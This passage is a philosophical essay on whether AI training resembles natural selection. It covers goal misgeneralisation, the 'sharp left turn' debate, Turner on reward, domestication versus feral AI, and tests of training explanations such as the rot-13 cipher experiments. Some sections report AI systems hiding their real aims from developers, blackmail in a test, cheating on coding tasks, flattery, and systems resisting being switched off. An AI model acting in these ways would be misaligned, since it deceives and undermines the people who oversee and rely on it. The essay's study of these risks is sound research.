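Real language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, because they assign some probability to every possible token. But a style with a chance of one in a billion is unlikely to turn up in a training run that samples a million answers, just as citrate use did not appear in eleven of Lenski's twelve populations. A real model also produces all its answers with the same weights, so when training makes one answer more likely, it changes the chances of many others, including some that were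 never sampled.

### Four differences from natural selection

The essay *Optimisation* contrasts outcomes that come from selection with outcomes that come from prediction. It counts gradient descent on Atari games and bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics as selection, and a hacker working out how to break into a computer as prediction. A reader objected in the comments that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no competition, and no step that accepts or rejects anything. Another replied that it selects from all the small steps it could take.

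The reply uses the word "chooses" loosely, since the program takes only one step and never tries the others. But it takes that step because of its expected effect on the loss. How this process differs from natural selection among wolves matters more than whether we call it selection.

| | Wolves | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Members of a population | Nothing, as there is one network | Answers from one network |
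| Source of change | Mutations, whether or not they help | The calculated slope of the loss | A calculation from the scores of sampled answers |
| How much changes at once | A small part of the genome at each birth | Usually all the weights at every step | Usually all the weights at every step |
| What counts as success | Leaving more cubs, which nobody set as a goal | A low loss, which developers chose | A high reward, which developers chose or trained a network to give |

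Pretraining fails Lewontin's first condition, that the members of a population differ, because it trains a single network. We therefore have to explain that network's behaviour by saying that training changed the network in a certain way because the change lowered the loss, not by saying that networks with that behaviour left more descendants.

Godfrey-Smith allowed selection to act on biased variation, but thought that it might then explain less. Gradient descent is an extreme case, because it calculates the direction of each change and leaves nothing for a later test to select. It is also far more efficient than the strict mutation test. In $T$ attempts on a constant slope, that test moves a network with $N$ weights downhill by about $T\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, while the network wanders at random by about $\sigma\sqrt{NT/2}$. The downhill movement overtakes the wandering only after about $\pi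 N$ attempts, which is about 23,500 for the network with 7,489 weights and billions for a large language model.

Since training changes all the weights together, byproducts should be common. A weight that helps the chatbot write long answers may also help it write polite ones, much as one gene could affect both a wolf's legs and its coat. But gradient descent separates causes in a way that natural selection doesn't, by calculating how the loss would change if each weight alone changed slightly. This is close to running an experiment on every weight, something Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini had objected that natural selection cannot do.

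The calculation is about weights, though, not the properties we use to describe a behaviour. If two properties always occur together in the training data, like the flies and dark dots around Fodor's pond, a network gets the same loss by responding to either. We would then need to experiment on the trained network to learn which one it responds to.

Developers also choose the loss or the reward with a goal in mind, much as Fodor's Granny had a price in mind when she bred her zinnias. But training doesn't necessarily select for what the developers wanted, because the program adjusts the model according to the loss or reward values and not the developers' intentions, as in the case of the long-winded chatbot.

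### Whether training can alter a plan

Cummins argued that natural selection can only "trim the set" of plans and cannot alter an organism's plan. A network's weights are the closest thing it has to a plan, and every step of gradient descent changes them. His premise is therefore false of gradient descent, so his argument doesn't rule out explaining a network's behaviour by its training.

This also helps with Sober's stricter question of why an *individual* has a trait. A wolf with different parents would have been a different wolf, but a network exists before its training begins. If the developers of the invented chatbot had used other ratings, the same network would have ended up with different weights and might have given short answers. Training is therefore more like Sam's teachers than like the rule that admitted him to the classroom. But teaching isn't selection, so Cummins could reply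 that the comparison supports him, because a plan is explained by whatever changed it, and in gradient descent that is a calculation, with no rival plans to select from.

The mutation scheme is a better case for judging Cummins's view, because it separates the two jobs he thought we should keep apart. Random numbers alter the weights, and a test decides whether to keep the result. Cummins would say that only the random numbers explain the network's plan. But the random numbers average zero, so if the program kept every mutation, the weights would drift in no particular direction and the network would almost certainly learn nothing. The loss falls only because of the test. The test never changes a weight, but after thousands of steps it explains why the weights have the values they do. This supports Neander's claim that selection does more than remove things.

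Her argument about the early steps of a complex trait also applies to reinforcement learning. Suppose one answer in 1,000 works through a sum step by step, and one in 1,000 of those also checks the result. Only one answer in a million does both, so a training run that sampled 100,000 answers would probably never produce one. But if the program rewards step-by-step working until nearly every answer includes it, the next 100,000 answers should include about 100 that also check the result, and the program can then reward checking too. The reward for step-by-step working helps explain how checking became common, even though it was not given for checking.

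Cummins's argument still applies to an answer that training has not yet made likely. The program can't reward an answer until the model writes it, so the reward doesn't explain why the model could write it the first time. Pretraining, earlier rounds of reinforcement learning, or luck in sampling may explain that.

### Functions that come from training

If training can explain why part of a network is there, it may also give that part a function in the selected-effect sense. Philosophers have taken this up because, according to teleosemantic theories of mind, what a mental state represents depends on its function. Neander, for example, holds that a state in a toad's brain represents small, dark, moving things because natural selection favoured toads in which seeing such things reliably caused that state.

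Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models can meet this condition. They treat training as a form of artificial selection and say that a set of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. They say the crucial difference from natural selection is that changes in training are directed, but they don't think this matters here, because both processes provide a goal and a standard for what counts as pursuing it normally or abnormally.

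Their conclusion is reasonable, but their comparison overlooks some differences. They say that sets of weights that reduce error are more likely to be retained. That is true of the mutation scheme, but gradient descent replaces the weights at every step. It also makes each change because the change is expected to help, before testing whether it does, much as a sundial maker puts up a rod because he expects it to cast a useful shadow. If the step is too large, the loss may rise.

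But training continues for many more steps, which makes it fit the selected-effect theory better. If a part of the network raises the loss, later steps will tend to weaken it. A part that is still strong at the end may be there because it kept lowering the loss, much as hearts persist because animals with defective ones died. But a part can also survive because it has no effect on the loss, or because it shares weights with something useful. We can't infer a part's function from its presence alone, and would have to know how the loss responded to it during training.

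Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, with no description of the rules or the board. Other researchers trained a separate program to read the board position from the network's internal activity, and the program got only 1.7 per cent of the squares wrong. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted different moves, so the activity has a causal-role function in predicting moves. Training scored the network only on its predictions, so it plausibly strengthened this activity because tracking the board improved those predictions. But the experiment on the finished network doesn't establish that history, and a selected-effect theorist would want evidence of it.

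A language model goes through several kinds of training, so its functions may change along the way. Grzankowski and colleagues compare it with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds to make it a better toy. The makers of WD-40 designed it to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little sign that the company has changed the basic formula to make it lubricate better. Grzankowski and colleagues think a new use gives a thing a new function only if people also develop it for that use. On this view, Play-Doh became a toy, but WD-40 is still only a water displacer.

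By this test, a base model's function is to predict the next token. When developers train it further to answer questions or give advice, it acquires those functions too. To explain why one model answers baseball questions well and another gives good baking advice, we have to mention what each one's training favoured, since both predict the next token.

The long-winded chatbot is a hard case for this view. If functions come from what designers intend, the length of its answers has no function, because its developers never meant them to be long. But if the reward model scored answers higher for being long, then training did develop the chatbot to give long answers, and their length has a function that nobody wanted. The training matters more than the intention in explaining the behaviour, since the developers could have intended short answers and still got long ones.

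### Using a model's history against it

People also use a model's training to argue that it doesn't really think or understand. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of these arguments. Some people argue that training already explains the behaviour, so we don't need to suppose there is a mind behind it. Others argue that a model trained this way can't have a mind. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021, for example, that a language model's text cannot express an intention to communicate, because the model's training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener.

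Grzankowski and colleagues set two tests for the claim that an AI's training explains its behaviour without appeal to a mind. Both are harder to pass than they look. First, the explanation from training must compete with the one that mentions a mind, so that accepting one means rejecting the other. Second, it must be the better explanation.

Training a model to predict the next token may have taught it to reason, because reasoning helps with prediction. If the text so far is "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", then predicting the next word is itself a problem in logic. The model's answer could then be explained both by its training and by its reasoning, so having been trained only to predict the next token doesn't show that it isn't reasoning. Similarly, we don't usually think that wolves can't see deer because natural selection shaped them.

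Sometimes the two explanations compete. A model trained on many descriptions of pain by people who felt it may say that it is in pain. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this training plausibly explains the whole report, even if the model feels nothing. The report by itself is therefore poor evidence of pain.

Their complaint about the second test applies to many explanations of AI behaviour, including those that have nothing to do with minds. They point out that "it was trained to predict text" fits whatever a model does and can't be used to predict what the model will do next. People offer it only in retrospect. If we say instead that a model can keep track of what people believe, we can predict that it will pass other tests of that ability, and that prediction may be wrong.

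This criticism is fair when an explanation mentions only the general aim of training, but an explanation based on training history can be much more specific. For example, if a chatbot rambles because its preference data favoured long answers, then balancing the data should stop its answers from growing longer, which Singhal and colleagues could test.

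## 2019–2026: the dispute over human evolution as a guide to AI training

Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but few people today try to leave as many as they can. Many use contraception, and some want no children. People who worry about advanced AI often take this as a warning. They explain what humans want by selection, then use that explanation to predict what AI training will produce.

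The argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for passing on their genes.
2. Humans nevertheless came to want other things, such as sweet food, sex and friendship.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in whatever respects produced this mismatch.
4. Therefore, a trained AI may come to want something other than what its developers trained it for.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, but the first is also less secure than it looks. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack M. Davis between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist compares nature with a dairy farmer. We say the farmer breeds cows for milk, although we could insist that he is "really" breeding them for fitness, since the cows he prefers have the most calves. If we described nature the same way, we would say it selected humans for mating, hunting, making allies and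 avoiding disease, and humans do want many of these things.

In Sober's terms, there was selection for hunger and friendship because they helped our ancestors leave more descendants. Nobody had heard of genes, so nobody had a wish to spread them, and there was no selection for such a wish.

The mismatch is still real, since the taste for sweetness that led our ancestors to ripe fruit now leads us to ice cream. Developers would have a similar problem if an AI learned to pursue something that merely accompanied good answers during training. This would be one form of goal misgeneralisation.

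### From "may" to "almost certainly"

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the argument an influential form in 2019. They considered search processes that produce something which itself searches. Evolution searches through genomes and keeps those that spread. It produced the human brain, which searches through imagined plans and keeps those that seem good. The brain judges a plan by whether it will bring food, affection or status, not by how many descendants will follow. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training might likewise produce a network that judges plans by some standard other than its reward. The human case is good evidence for this modest conclusion, since one example is enough to show that something can happen.

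Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, made the bolder prediction that AI systems would at some point start working very well far outside the conditions of their training, much as humans came to reshape the world and chimpanzees did not. He called this a "sharp left turn". He thought a system's alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue what its developers intended, would predictably fail to carry over to the new conditions even though its abilities did.

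In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody could easily have predicted from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream or that peacocks would grow huge tails. In their view, a mature AI's preferences will be practically impossible to predict and will almost certainly not match ours.

The human case supports this version much less. To conclude that a mismatch is almost certain, we would want to know how often such processes produce one. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks that evolution kept the brains of every species except ours mostly in line with reproduction, so serious mismatches would be rare if we counted by species. Davis's pessimist replies that humans are the only case in which such a process has produced general intelligence, but that leaves him with a sample of one.

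### Pope on culture

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that the human leap had a specific cause that AI training lacks. Nearly all of what an animal learns disappears when it dies. Only its genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes these very slowly. Humans got around this by teaching their children, so each generation could start from what the last one knew.

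Pope estimated how much learning had been going to waste. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes

$$2 \times 31{,}536{,}000 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion}$$

adjustments in the time that evolution takes one step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survives as culture, culture moves more than 100,000 times as fast as genes. The figures are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

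AI developers put most of their computing power into training the network itself. To copy evolution, they would have to run a network through a billion steps of learning, delete it, and then slightly adjust a separate set of instructions for building the next one. They do usually start each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses so much more computation than the last that reusing the old work would not produce a comparable leap.

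Pope illustrated the point with an invented car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. An investigation finds that insane space clowns run the company and have fitted landmines as hubcaps. This finding is no evidence about whether other companies' cars will explode, because those companies don't use landmines.

We can put the point in terms of probability. Suppose we are 20 per cent confident that learning systems have a general tendency to make sudden leaps, and that such a tendency would have made the human leap certain. What we should conclude from the leap depends on how likely it was without any such tendency:

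| Chance of the human leap without a general tendency | Confidence in the tendency after learning of the leap |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 20 per cent |

The bottom row shows Pope's position. If culture was bound to cause a leap once it could preserve what people learned, the leap isn't evidence of anything more general.

### Kulveit's and Mowshowitz's replies

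Kulveit answered that Pope had the evolutionary history wrong. Animals have many ways to pass things on besides genes. Parents teach, young animals imitate, and beavers leave dams for their offspring. In two regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing, which seems to equip it to learn by imitation. If passing on learning was so valuable and monkeys could already do it, it is odd that they gained almost none of the benefit.

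He suggested that the decisive event may have been the start of culture as a second kind of evolution, in which ideas spread and compete. In that case, our ancestors may have had plenty of capacity to pass things on but lacked some particular discovery, and a process that depends on one discovery can change very suddenly. Kulveit didn't claim to know that this happened, but he concluded that nobody understands the rise of culture well enough to rule out similar leaps in AI.

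A commenter reasonably answered the first part of Kulveit's objection. A beaver's dam helps its young, but they don't learn from it how to build a better one. Pope could say that animals' learning does not build up over generations and keep most of his argument. Kulveit's doubt about the cause is harder to answer. If we aren't sure that the leap was bound to happen once people could teach their children, we belong somewhere above the bottom row of the table, though we have no good way to tell how far.

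Kulveit also thought AI training had a bottleneck of its own. Anything new you explained to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did not carry over to a new chat, much as what an animal has learned is lost when it dies.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected to the claim that evolution tells us nothing. He argued that people would surely have found it reassuring about AI if humans had built civilisation at a steady pace over millions of years and had consciously tried to spread their genes throughout. The opposite should therefore worry them at least a little. He also thought that if major car companies really were fitting landmines, we would have learned something about how far to trust companies.

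Mowshowitz is right about how evidence works, but his example works only if the reassuring history was a real possibility. Pope replied that such a history would have contradicted nearly everything he believed about how learning systems gain abilities. If Pope is right, we learn little from its absence.

Pope and Mowshowitz disagreed less about what could happen next. Pope accepted that AI might advance very quickly if AI systems did AI research or collected their own training data. He thought collecting their own data was the riskier of the two and more like human culture, although neither would put to use a billionfold store of learning that had previously been wasted. Mowshowitz thought both closely resembled how humans had made their leap, by working out how to teach each other and creating material to teach from.

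Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, traces part of this disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems. He replaces evolution with an imaginary designer who sets up the first humans and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. Developers who check a model's behaviour throughout training are in a much better position than this designer, but they give up some of that advantage if they let systems learn on their own for long periods. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic.

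### Whether modern humans are the same system

Pope argued that the ice cream example, despite appearances, does not show that a system can behave well in the conditions that shaped it and badly in new ones. People who eat ice cream today did not grow up on the savannah and then move to a city. A child who grows up near an ice cream shop has a brain that learned from different experiences from those of her ancestors, and Pope counted this as a separate training run. Developers expect two networks trained on different data to behave differently.

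This criticism is fair for many examples, but not all. Women who had grown up before the contraceptive pill existed began taking it as adults in the 1960s. They wanted much the same things as before, but the pill changed the results of acting on those wants. Pope could reply that people never stop learning, so their training never ends. That is true, but developers may also keep training their models after people start using them.

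Mowshowitz wondered why anyone should find Pope's account comforting. If people's values depend so heavily on the details of their upbringing, an AI's values may depend just as heavily on the details of its training, which developers keep changing. Pope would agree that values depend on these details, but if they come from the training data, developers can study and change that data, whereas evolution had no control over what a child would see.

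### Turner on reward

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward shapes an AI trained by reinforcement learning without necessarily becoming its goal. He was disputing a different assumption. People often suppose that such an AI will want reward, or at least that it ought to if training has worked.

The simplest form of reinforcement learning changes the weights $w$ after each action by

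$$\Delta w = \eta\, r\, \frac{\partial \ln p(\text{action})}{\partial w},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the action, $r$ is the reward, and $\eta$ is again the step size. The reward only determines how strongly the training program reinforces what the network has just done. Nothing in the formula requires the network to know that there is such a thing as reward.

Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts litter in a bin. The training program strengthens whatever led the robot to the litter and then to the bin. If the robot never presses the button itself, the program never strengthens button-pressing, even though that would earn the most reward. The robot may simply end up disposed to put litter in bins. Turner said that people needed to argue that an AI would come to pursue reward, rather than assume it. He didn't claim that this could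 never happen.

His argument supports the conclusion that a trained AI may want something other than its reward, but also makes that conclusion less alarming. The trainer wanted a tidy street, so he has no reason to be disappointed that the robot doesn't care about the button. Similarly, nobody thinks dog breeding has failed because dogs don't try to have as many puppies as possible. But we also can't infer from a good score that the robot has a good goal. A robot that likes clean streets and one that likes full bins would earn the same reward until the second one started tipping out bins to fill them again.

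### Breeding instead of natural selection

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2022 that animal breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because people can deliberately shape the training. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably show both traits across the range of behaviour we see in people today. He expected such breeding to stop working eventually, but perhaps only far beyond present human abilities, provided that the smartest of the friendly humans kept managing it carefully.

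Dog breeding is an encouraging example, because breeders have produced many breeds that hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and the breeds that do are mostly ones bred for aggression. But the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* gives two examples of breeding going wrong. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, they got insects that ate each other's larvae instead of insects that bred less. When breeders chose the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer.

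The optimist replies that these results surprise only a breeder who hasn't thought about what he is rewarding. A hen can come first in her coop by laying more eggs or by keeping the others from laying, and the breeder rewards both. If he compared whole coops instead, he would no longer reward bullying. But this is easy to see once we know the results, and it doesn't show that the breeder could have listed every such loophole beforehand.

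An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads, replied to Christiano with the example of tigers. Their bright orange coats stand out to humans, but deer have trouble telling orange from green, so natural selection didn't work against the colour. Developers' tests may likewise miss some traits. Dog breeders at least start with an animal they know well, yet they still produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

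Davis disputed the suggestion that a network with good test results could have learned almost anything. Many different networks would give the right answers in training, but gradient descent tends to find ones that compute relatively simple functions. The outcome is therefore less random than the number of possible networks would suggest. But what is simple for a network may look strange to us. Some image classifiers, for instance, rely on patterns in photographs that do help to identify the object but that people don't notice. Developers may therefore still not know what a network will learn from their data.

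Gradient descent also has advantages over breeding. A breeder has to wait for useful variation to appear and can't breed a dog that speaks English, whereas developers can give a network billions of examples of the output they want. A language model can also learn from ordinary text what people mean by being helpful, while no dog has genes that describe a good companion. A model may understand its developers' goals without sharing them, but training can at least draw on that understanding. Natural selection couldn't do this with our ancestors, because they didn't know about genes.

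### Domestication and going feral

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use the comparison with breeding against a different argument, which Dan Hendrycks made in 2023. He argued that competition among AI systems would meet Lewontin's three conditions, and that the systems would become selfish and seek power because natural selection usually favours selfishness. Hendrycks was concerned with selection among many systems over successive generations, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with what training does to a single system.

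Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet the three conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and owners often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. This selection has made many dogs the opposite of selfish. Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, but his conclusion holds only for *blind* selection, which nobody guides. Boudry and Friederich call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are at best partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

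Boudry and Friederich judged that AI systems were still domesticated, because people decided which ones to build, copy and release. They didn't conclude that such systems are safe, because people breed some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. They also agreed with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for computing time without human control, blind selection could favour systems that resist being switched off.

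A clever system might also notice what its developers are selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would have to be selfish already to do this, so such deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. This reply works against Hendrycks, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that training could give a system unwanted goals without any competition between systems.

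### The charge that the theory predicts nothing

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the broadest attack on the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, an AI automation company that they announced as a startup developing virtual work environments (quoted in Mowshowitz, *You Better Mechanize*). They open their essay by saying that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in the outcome of the dispute.

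They object to the comparison with evolution partly for a reason like Pope's. Natural selection can act on a brain only through the genome, which holds far less information than the brain and none of what the animal learns. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network directly, so they think it is more like the way a child learns. If a child grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, you can be fairly sure that the child will come to think so too.

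Barnett and colleagues' more serious charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares have a theory that "only ever explains data after the fact". They say the two did not foresee language models or expect systems as capable as today's to be so easy to make friendly, but always found their theory compatible with what had happened. The book discounts friendly behaviour because developers trained the models to show it. Barnett and colleagues compare this with suspecting that a co-worker who brings home-made biscuits to the office is planning to poison everyone. Many motives could lead someone to share biscuits, but without further evidence we don't take the sinister ones seriously.

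To assess the charge, we need to separate the claim that *some* mismatch will arise between what developers train for and what an AI comes to want from claims about *which* mismatch it will be. Yudkowsky and Soares assert that there will be a mismatch, but say that it is practically impossible to predict which one.

Explaining behaviours without predicting them is acceptable in principle. Physicists can't predict which radon atom will decay next, but they can check the overall rate. The argument from human evolution includes no comparable prediction to check, such as how many systems will have mismatched goals, how bad the mismatches will be, or how capable a system must be before they appear.

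If any mismatch counts, the first claim is too easy to satisfy. Singhal and colleagues trained models that wrote longer answers than anyone had asked for, and few people on either side would have doubted that faults of this kind would occur. If only a catastrophic mismatch counts, no observation short of a superintelligent AI could refute the claim, and by then it may be too late to use the result. So the charge is correct about the claim as it stands, but defenders could answer it by saying what they expect to see in weaker systems.

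Someone could refute the second claim by repeatedly and correctly predicting what a training process will instil. Davis's optimist thinks that aliens who watched early humans could have predicted that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun. That is plausible, but the aliens would be using what they had seen people enjoy. If they had known only that natural selection favours the spread of genes, the prediction would have been much harder. Yudkowsky and Soares may therefore be right that we can't work out an AI's preferences from its training objective alone, but developers can also look at the data and at how the model behaves partway through training.

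### Bad behaviour as evidence

In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of bad behaviour in existing models, including blackmail in a test, regular cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery, and a chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler". They say they would expect such behaviour if AI systems had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans do everything on the list, so it fits "human drives" better.

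Barnett and colleagues have a point, since a theory that can't say which goals will arise gets little support from any particular one. But they also treat harmless behaviour as strong evidence on their own side, and we can check how the two kinds of evidence compare. Suppose that one theory gives each model a 30 per cent chance of misbehaving badly in some test, and its rival gives 10 per cent. A model that misbehaves triples the odds in favour of the first theory. A model that behaves well multiplies them by

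$$\frac{0.7}{0.9} \approx 0.78.$$

So one bad result can reasonably count for more than one good result, but five good results in a row would outweigh one bad one if the tests were independent. Yudkowsky and Soares can't treat misbehaviour as support for their theory while giving no weight to good behaviour in the same tests.

They could say that both theories predict good behaviour in a model trained to seem friendly. The tests would then provide little evidence either way, and even misbehaviour would not support the theory much unless the training made it especially surprising.

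Barnett had complained before about the lack of predictions, and one critic answered that a prediction can only favour a theory over a particular rival. People who feared powerful AI had predicted that it would arrive within decades and act as a unified agent, which many others had denied. They lacked distinctive predictions only when compared with people who expected the same kind of AI but a good outcome, and those people had none either. This is a good defence against the charge of never having predicted anything, but it doesn't strengthen the comparison with evolution, since someone can expect powerful AI soon without believing that training resembles natural selection.

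When another forum reposted the essay in January 2026, readers of Barnett and colleagues discussed the same question. One argued that the case for AI risk has to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The reader added that when researchers produce such behaviour in a weaker model, sceptics dismiss the experiment as artificial. That is a fair complaint about sceptics who ask for evidence and then won't accept any. But a logical argument still depends on its premises, and the premise that training resembles evolution in the relevant respects is a factual claim about training.

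Another reader thought it hardly mattered whether an AI's drives were alien, because humans want different things from one another, and a single selfish human with superhuman intelligence could be a disaster for everyone else. If so, Barnett and colleagues may be right that the bad behaviour on the list is human, but that would not be very reassuring.

### Predictions that don't involve catastrophe

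A forum thread, *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, asks what else the comparison with evolution has got right. One contributor offered a list:

| In evolution | In AI training |
|---|---|
| A species adapts to a narrow niche and does badly outside it. | A network fits its training data too closely and does badly on new data. |
| A species in a new environment loses structures it no longer uses. | A network trained on a second task loses its skill at the first. |
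| There is a best mutation rate, neither too high nor too low. | There is a best step size. |
| Resistant bacteria lose out to ordinary ones when there is no antibiotic. | Networks trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs usually do worse overall. |

Another contributor objected that people already knew all of this about networks and had matched it to evolution afterwards. He thought the brain had been a more useful guide, since researchers had taken ideas from it that then worked in AI, including the layout of image-recognition networks and replaying past experiences during training. He knew of no comparable success for evolution.

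The first contributor answered that the step size, which developers usually reduce as training goes on, offered a real test. More complex organisms generally have lower mutation rates, so someone clever might have predicted that the step size should fall as a network grows more complex. But nobody in the thread could name a person who had done so, and the contributor asked whether a falling step size still works best when a network isn't becoming more complex. If it does, complexity isn't the reason to reduce it, and the match with evolution is a coincidence.

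The list also has little to do with goals. Even if someone had predicted every item on it from evolution, we would have learned that evolution and AI training both lose unused skills and adapt too narrowly, but not whether a trained AI will have the wrong goals.

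## 2021–2026: tests of training explanations by prediction and experiment

The comparison with evolution has produced few testable predictions. Researchers have done better by reasoning directly from the task a network learned during training.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, took their method from the study of animals. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later, so we would expect them to remember places better than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried seeds. A 1989 experiment found that they do. A language model spends most of its training predicting the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues asked what mistakes that training should lead to when people use the model for something else.

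### Mistakes predicted from the training task

Their main example was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The best-known version, rot-13, uses a shift of 13 and turns "Stay here!" into "Fgnl urer!". To decode a message, you move every letter back 13 places, which works equally well whatever the message says.

A language model given a coded message has to find the most probable original. By Bayes' rule,

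$$P(\text{message} \mid \text{code}) \propto P(\text{code} \mid \text{message}) \times P(\text{message}).$$

The first factor on the right-hand side is how well a message fits the code, and the second is how common the message is in ordinary text. Only one message fits a given code, so the first factor should be zero for all the others, and it shouldn't matter how common they are. But a network learns from examples and rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero. Suppose it gives the correct message a fit of 0.9 and a similar, wrong message a fit of 0.01. If the wrong message is 1,000 times as common, multiplying the two factors gives it a relative score of 10, compared with 0.9 for the correct message.

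McCoy and colleagues claimed only that a network's mistakes should look as if it carried out this calculation, not that it actually does so. They predicted that models would decode messages more accurately when the answer was a likely piece of text. They also predicted that the likelihood of the input would have a smaller effect, and that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty.

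To test this, they took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less probable versions by swapping in unlikely words of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). Then they shuffled all but the first and last words of these to get very improbable ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave these results:

| What varied | Task | Correct when more probable | Correct when less probable |
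|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Input | Encoding in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Task | Common and rare versions of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

Some of the wrong answers were good English. GPT-4 was asked to decode a sentence encoded with the rarer shift of 12. The sentence was about something that "was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

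This is a success for explaining behaviour by training. McCoy and colleagues derived a pattern of mistakes from the training task, and the experiments could have failed to find it. However, their argument can't be used to predict the size of the effect, and it gave no reason to expect 13 per cent rather than 30. It also applies only where a model makes mistakes, so they chose tasks that were hard for GPT-4.

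Something other than next-word prediction could also explain the result. People reading bad handwriting also guess the likelier word, and they do better at tasks they have practised. Any system that learns from examples and is unsure of the answer might show some of the same pattern. Training on next-word prediction adds a reason to expect the pattern even when a task has a simple, exact rule, and a reason to measure probability by what is common on the internet.

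In the journal version of 2024, McCoy and colleagues tested five models from four companies and found the same tendencies.

### What happened with newer models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1 on some of the same tasks as GPT-4. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable.

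In initial tests, o1 was accurate even on rare versions of tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 100 per cent for first letters. But it used far more reasoning tokens on the second-letter version, which suggests that this version was harder for it. McCoy and colleagues then made some of the tasks more difficult. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

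McCoy and colleagues took o1's results as support for their approach, because reasoning training explained the improvement and next-word prediction explained what remained of the old pattern. But this was a weaker test than the original, because they had said beforehand that reasoning training might weaken the pattern and that next-word training might preserve it. If the pattern had vanished, they could have credited the reasoning training. To predict how much of it would survive, they would have needed to know how strongly each kind of training shaped the model, and OpenAI hadn't published the details.

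*Strategy-Induct* (2026) used shift ciphers to test a method for writing better instructions. The method helped more with the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions explained how to count past the end of the alphabet. Some of the difficulty with rare shifts may therefore come from ordinary counting mistakes. The models included o3-mini, a successor to o1, but the analysis did not compare likely messages with unlikely ones.

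*Pattern over Pixels* (2026) found a related tendency in models that write code from images. When one part of a repeated pattern differed, the models often wrote code for the unbroken pattern, especially if the difference was hard to see. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.3 answered 806 of 1,440 examples without reasoning tokens, and 93.2 per cent of those answers were biased towards the pattern. Models showed less bias when they reasoned for longer, but they set the length themselves, so the easier examples could account for some of this. The experiment isn't a repeat of the cipher test, but it suggests that a bias towards the expected answer persists in models newer than GPT-4, at least when they answer at once.

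### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

McCoy and colleagues could predict the mistakes of several companies' models because those models had turned out alike. Models need not turn out alike, because different networks may do a task equally well in different ways, just as Hempel's artificial pump could do the work of a heart. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that such functional equivalents become rarer as the task gets harder.

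They call one task harder than another if everything that can do the harder task can also do the easier one. In symbols, if $S_A$ is the set of solutions to the harder task and $S_B$ the set for the easier one, then

$$S_A \subseteq S_B.$$

The harder task therefore can't have more solutions than the easier one. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle, because the set of solutions shrinks as difficulty grows. For example, many networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer could sort photographs of real scenes into 1,000 categories.

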